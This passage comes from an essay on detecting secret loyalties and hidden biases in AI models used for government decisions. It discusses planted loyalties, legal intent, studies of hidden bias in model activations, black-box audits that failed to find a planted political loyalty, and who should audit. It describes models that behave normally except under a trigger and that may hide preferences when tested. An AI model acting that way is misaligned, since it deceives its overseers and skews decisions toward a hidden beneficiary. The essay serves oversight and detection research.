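| An insider at the developer | The tilt began with one version | Change logs, access records, and training data marked with who added it |
| The developer | The tilt survived several versions and complaints | Reward rules, approvals, test results and managers' messages |
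| The deployer | The tilt depends on its instructions or settings | Drafts of the instructions, and its reasons for choosing this model |

No experiment on the outputs can distinguish the insider from the developer, because both would have acted through the same model. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that the best evidence of deliberate insertion is in the parts of the system the attacker had to touch. Tampering can leave traces in logs, data, the history of code changes and the differences between saved versions of the model. An accidental loyalty involves no such tampering. But a log without traces of tampering doesn't clear everyone, because a person with enough access to alter the training data may also be able to alter the log.

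The same essay observes that accidental loyalties would make it easier to pass off deliberate ones as accidents, and that a loyalty is less incriminating if its beneficiary is prominent in the training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in 1,000 has a planted loyalty to the developer's famous chief executive and one in 100 acquires such a loyalty by accident. If an investigator finds the loyalty, the probability that someone planted it is only about 9 per cent. If the beneficiary is instead an obscure engineer, and planted loyalties are just as common but accidental ones occur in only one model in 100,000, the probability is about 99 per cent.

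That figure still does not show that the engineer is the culprit, since a colleague might have framed him. According to the essay, a loyalty that seems designed to avoid discovery is more incriminating than an ordinary quirk. An employee might claim that he had built a disloyal model for research and that its conversations had leaked into the training data. Records from the time of the research, such as an approved project plan, would support that claim better than anything he said afterwards.

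A deployer can favour a bidder on purpose without writing anything suspicious. A ministry might test five models on old tenders and buy the one that most often chooses A. The ministry's instructions to the model would be neutral, and the developer would have done nothing wrong. The evidence would be in the test results for the four rejected models, which the ministry would have little reason to keep unless required to.

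### Whether a model can intend anything

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that the law should hold the people and companies that build and use AI software to objective standards, such as reasonable care, rather than look for intent in the software itself. On this view, a model's bias is more like a defect in a car than a motive.

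Others define intent by what a system does, so that the definition can apply to something without a mind. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues propose, roughly, that an agent intends an outcome if it would be willing to act differently once that outcome was guaranteed. Courts regularly find that a company intended something, though a company has no mind either, and this gives the approach some support. But courts base those findings on what the company's employees intended, and there may be no person whose purpose matches an AI model's.

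An investigator can at least test a behavioural definition. She can write one bid under A's name whose profits go to a rival, and another from an unknown firm that A secretly owns. She states these facts in the file and asks the model for the better bid. A model that merely associates A's name with quality will tend to choose the first, while a model that pursues A's interests will choose the second. Preferring the second bid across many such cases would resemble acting "because of" the benefit to A, whether or not models have minds. However, a model that recognised the test might hide the preference.

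Courts have sometimes avoided the problem by asking what a program's author knew. In 2017, after a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, a program run by the trading firm B2C2 sold ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades and argued that B2C2 must have known the buyers were making a mistake, but no human at B2C2 had been watching. The Singapore International Commercial Court (2019) therefore considered what the programmer knew and intended when he wrote the software, and ruled for B2C2. The judge left open how to treat a more autonomous AI. That caution is sensible, because the engineers who train a language model do not choose its individual answers the way B2C2's programmer chose the prices.

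Judging developers by what they know fits Selmi's argument about Amazon's hiring algorithm. He also recommends that employers test an algorithm on a group of people before using it for real decisions, which he thinks would plainly be lawful. A company that does this may learn about a bias in time to remove it.

However, a rule based only on knowledge could discourage such tests, because a developer that never tests for a tilt can truthfully say it did not know of one. The doctrine of wilful blindness partly solves this problem. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A duty of care would go further and cover a developer that never thought about the matter, if a reasonable developer would have tested for a tilt. But that would be a finding of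 carelessness, which should not be treated as a finding of favouritism.

The choice between these positions depends on the investigator's purpose. For damages and deterrence, the intent of the people behind the model matters, because a model has no money to pay damages and the threat of punishment can deter an engineer but not a training process. A ministry deciding whether to keep the reviewer has more reason to care about the behavioural kind of intent, since a model that pursues A's interests may help A in ways nobody has tested.

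### A fair lender with a bias inside

An investigator with access to a model's internals can look for bias that doesn't appear in its answers. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, did this with mortgage applications. They created 1,500 pairs for Gemma-3-12B-IT, an openly available Google model. The applications in each pair had the same income, credit score, loan and county, but one applicant had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with white Americans.

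The model approved 27.27 per cent of the applications with white names and 27.13 per cent of those with Black names. It treated the two applicants differently in only 22 pairs, favouring the white name in 12 and the Black name in 10. An ordinary paired test would have found no racial bias.

Tripathy and Buckmann then examined Gemma's activations, the numbers it computes in 48 successive layers between prompt and answer. At each layer, they subtracted the activations for the white name from those for the Black name and averaged the result over all the pairs. The size of this average difference grew from near zero in the early layers to about 1,200 just before the last layer, then fell to about 8.

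To see whether the difference could affect decisions, the researchers added multiples of it to the activations while the model processed 32 approved applications with white names. Adding 40 times the difference in the middle layers turned nearly all the approvals into denials, but doing so in late layers had little effect. When they took the difference from a late layer and added it in a middle one, ten times the difference was enough to reverse all 32 approvals. They concluded that the model carries racial information that could change its decisions, but learns not to use it.

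Pushing applications with Black names in the opposite direction produced few approvals. In Qwen2.5-14B, however, decisions about applicants with Black names were easier to reverse. Llama-3.1-8B also gave equal approvals despite a growing internal difference, but it stopped producing coherent answers under the intervention, so the experiment could not show whether the difference mattered.

These were large interventions. The average difference was about 1 per cent of the size of the activations, so multiplying it by 40 produced a change of roughly 40 per cent, which no real application would cause. As a check, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the experiment with pairs of names from the same racial group and found a much weaker effect. But the differences between those names were smaller, so multiplying them by 40 also produced a smaller change. A fairer comparison would use changes of equal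 size.

The researchers also had another model search for instructions that would make Gemma treat the groups differently. The table shows the best result from each of four searches, on 500 new pairs.

| Search | White names approved | Black names approved | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.6% | 10.0% | 27.6 |
| 2 | 24.4% | 2.8% | 21.6 |
| 3 | 15.6% | 7.8% | 7.8 |
| 4 | 19.6% | 17.8% | 1.8 |

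None of the four instructions mentioned race, but the two that produced the largest gaps told the model to consider applicants' names and where they lived. The other two did not mention names and had much smaller effects. A human underwriter given an instruction to consider names might well understand that its purpose was to take race into account. A bank that wrote such an instruction would have to explain why, even if the developer had delivered a model that treated everyone equally.

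Gemma's internal difference is not discrimination if it doesn't change decisions, just as a manager who privately believes a stereotype but ignores it at work has not discriminated. Tripathy and Buckmann also acknowledge that demographic information might have harmless uses in other tasks, and they could not trace it to particular features inside the model with the standard tool they tried.

The same caution applies when an investigator searches a model for a secret loyalty. The model's activations will differ between company A and company B simply because it stores different information about each. She needs to compare A with many other well-known companies, and to test whether removing the signal specific to A removes a bias towards A that she has already measured in the model's real decisions. If it does, that would be good evidence that the model favours A because it is A, but it would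 not show who trained the model to do so.

### Audits of models with a planted loyalty

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether auditors could find a loyalty that the researchers knew was there. In narrow circumstances, their test models encouraged users to take extreme and harmful actions that would help one politician. Otherwise, the models behaved like ordinary assistants. In these black-box audits, the auditor could send prompts and read answers but not inspect the model's internals.

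The researchers varied how much the auditor knew in advance. They used five scripted methods, such as asking the model directly about its loyalty or letting it write both sides of a conversation. Each method produced 30 answers from each model at each level of knowledge. The totals below combine the three main models, which had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

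| What the auditor knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 |
| The objective may be a secret loyalty | 0 of 450 |
| The circumstances in which the loyalty appears, but not the politician | 0 of 450 |
| The politician, but not the circumstances | 21 of 450 (5%) |

Asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly worked in 17 per cent of attempts, the best result in the last row. Several other methods still found nothing. Petri, an automated agent that holds longer conversations with a model, could not reliably distinguish the disloyal models from ordinary ones at any of these four levels.

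When Petri was told both the politician and the circumstances, reviewers saw the loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of its conversations with the three main models, but by then it was only confirming a loyalty that had already been identified. The result also needs a comparison, because the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of conversations before the researchers altered it. In a separate check on the 7-billion-parameter model, scripted questions with full information produced the behaviour in 18 per cent of attempts for the right politician and 4 to 8 per cent for four others. An auditor would need the figures for the other four to judge how much of the 18 per cent to attribute to loyalty.

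A model's confession is also unreliable evidence, because models questioned this way often invent secret objectives to satisfy the questioner. An AI judge marked 106 answers as revealing the planted loyalty, but the researchers read them and found that only 71 did.

Some writers, including in *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, have hoped that loyalties may be easier to find than other hidden goals, because an auditor can list the likely beneficiaries. The paper suggests that an auditor could also pose as each candidate and watch for a change in the model's behaviour. Lamerton and Roger's results only partly support this idea, since knowing the beneficiary raised detection from zero to 5 per cent. The auditor may also have to guess the circumstances. With 100 candidates, 50 possible circumstances and 20 conversations for each combination, a full search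 would take 100,000 conversations.

Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another model rate random samples of 100 training conversations for anything worrying. When planted examples made up an eighth of the data, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were planted. When they made up about 3 per cent, one of the three worst-rated conversations was planted. These numbers are small, and the researchers warn that an attacker might disguise the data, but finding a single planted conversation would be enough to start an investigation. In an earlier experiment with a different hidden goal, the teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the goal, while the team that could only ask the model questions did not.

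These test models' disloyal answers are flagrant, so an auditor who sees one can object to it without statistics, but it is difficult to get a model to produce one. A reviewer that leans towards A in every near-tie gives answers that are each defensible, but evidence of its bias accumulates in ordinary work. Paired tests and counts of outcomes might therefore catch such a reviewer, even though the scripted audits failed. Those methods would probably have missed the test models, which behaved normally in ordinary conversations.

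A loyalty that combined both features would be harder to find than one with only one of them. Suppose a reviewer decides 10,000 near-ties and gives A a 60 per cent chance in only 100 of them, perhaps those involving one strategic technology. A would win about 10 more contracts than expected, which is 0.2 standard deviations in the full set. Even an investigator who knew which 100 to count would find a gap of only two standard deviations. She could learn more by rerunning those cases with the names exchanged. Lamerton and Roger did not test this kind of loyalty, and their models were much smaller than those governments are likely to use for important work.

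### When the beneficiary runs the audit

Auditors also need a reason to test for secret loyalties. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues that the U.S. executive branch has strong reasons to check whether its models favour their developers or a foreign state, but no comparable reason to check whether they favour the executive itself. The bodies best placed to test the models, including the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, are all part of the executive branch. The executive also awards contracts to AI companies, licenses exports of the chips they use and enforces antitrust law against them.

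As with the federal purchasing rules, a company that wants contracts may guess what would please the president and tilt its model that way without an order from any official. The company still acts intentionally under *Feeney*, since it chose the tilt because of its effect. But with no order to find in the records, an investigator would have to look at the developer's own messages and at whether changes to the model followed elections or contract talks.

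The argument shows a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that any such loyalty exists. Executive branch officials may also resist a president's wishes, and a model that flattered one president would embarrass the next. Still, few institutions would accept an audit in which the suspected beneficiary chose the auditor, set the standard and kept the results classified.

The foundation wants Congress to give the job to the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or to a new body with similar independence. The evaluator would report to Congress and publish its results where possible. This would help most when different parties control Congress and the presidency. When one party controls both, the evaluator's overseers may be little more willing than the president to hear bad news. Congress could address that by giving the minority party its own right to order tests and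 see the results, since that party would have a strong reason to look for a model that favoured the other side. The minority might also falsely claim to find loyalties, so both parties would need access to the same model versions and records to check each other's findings.
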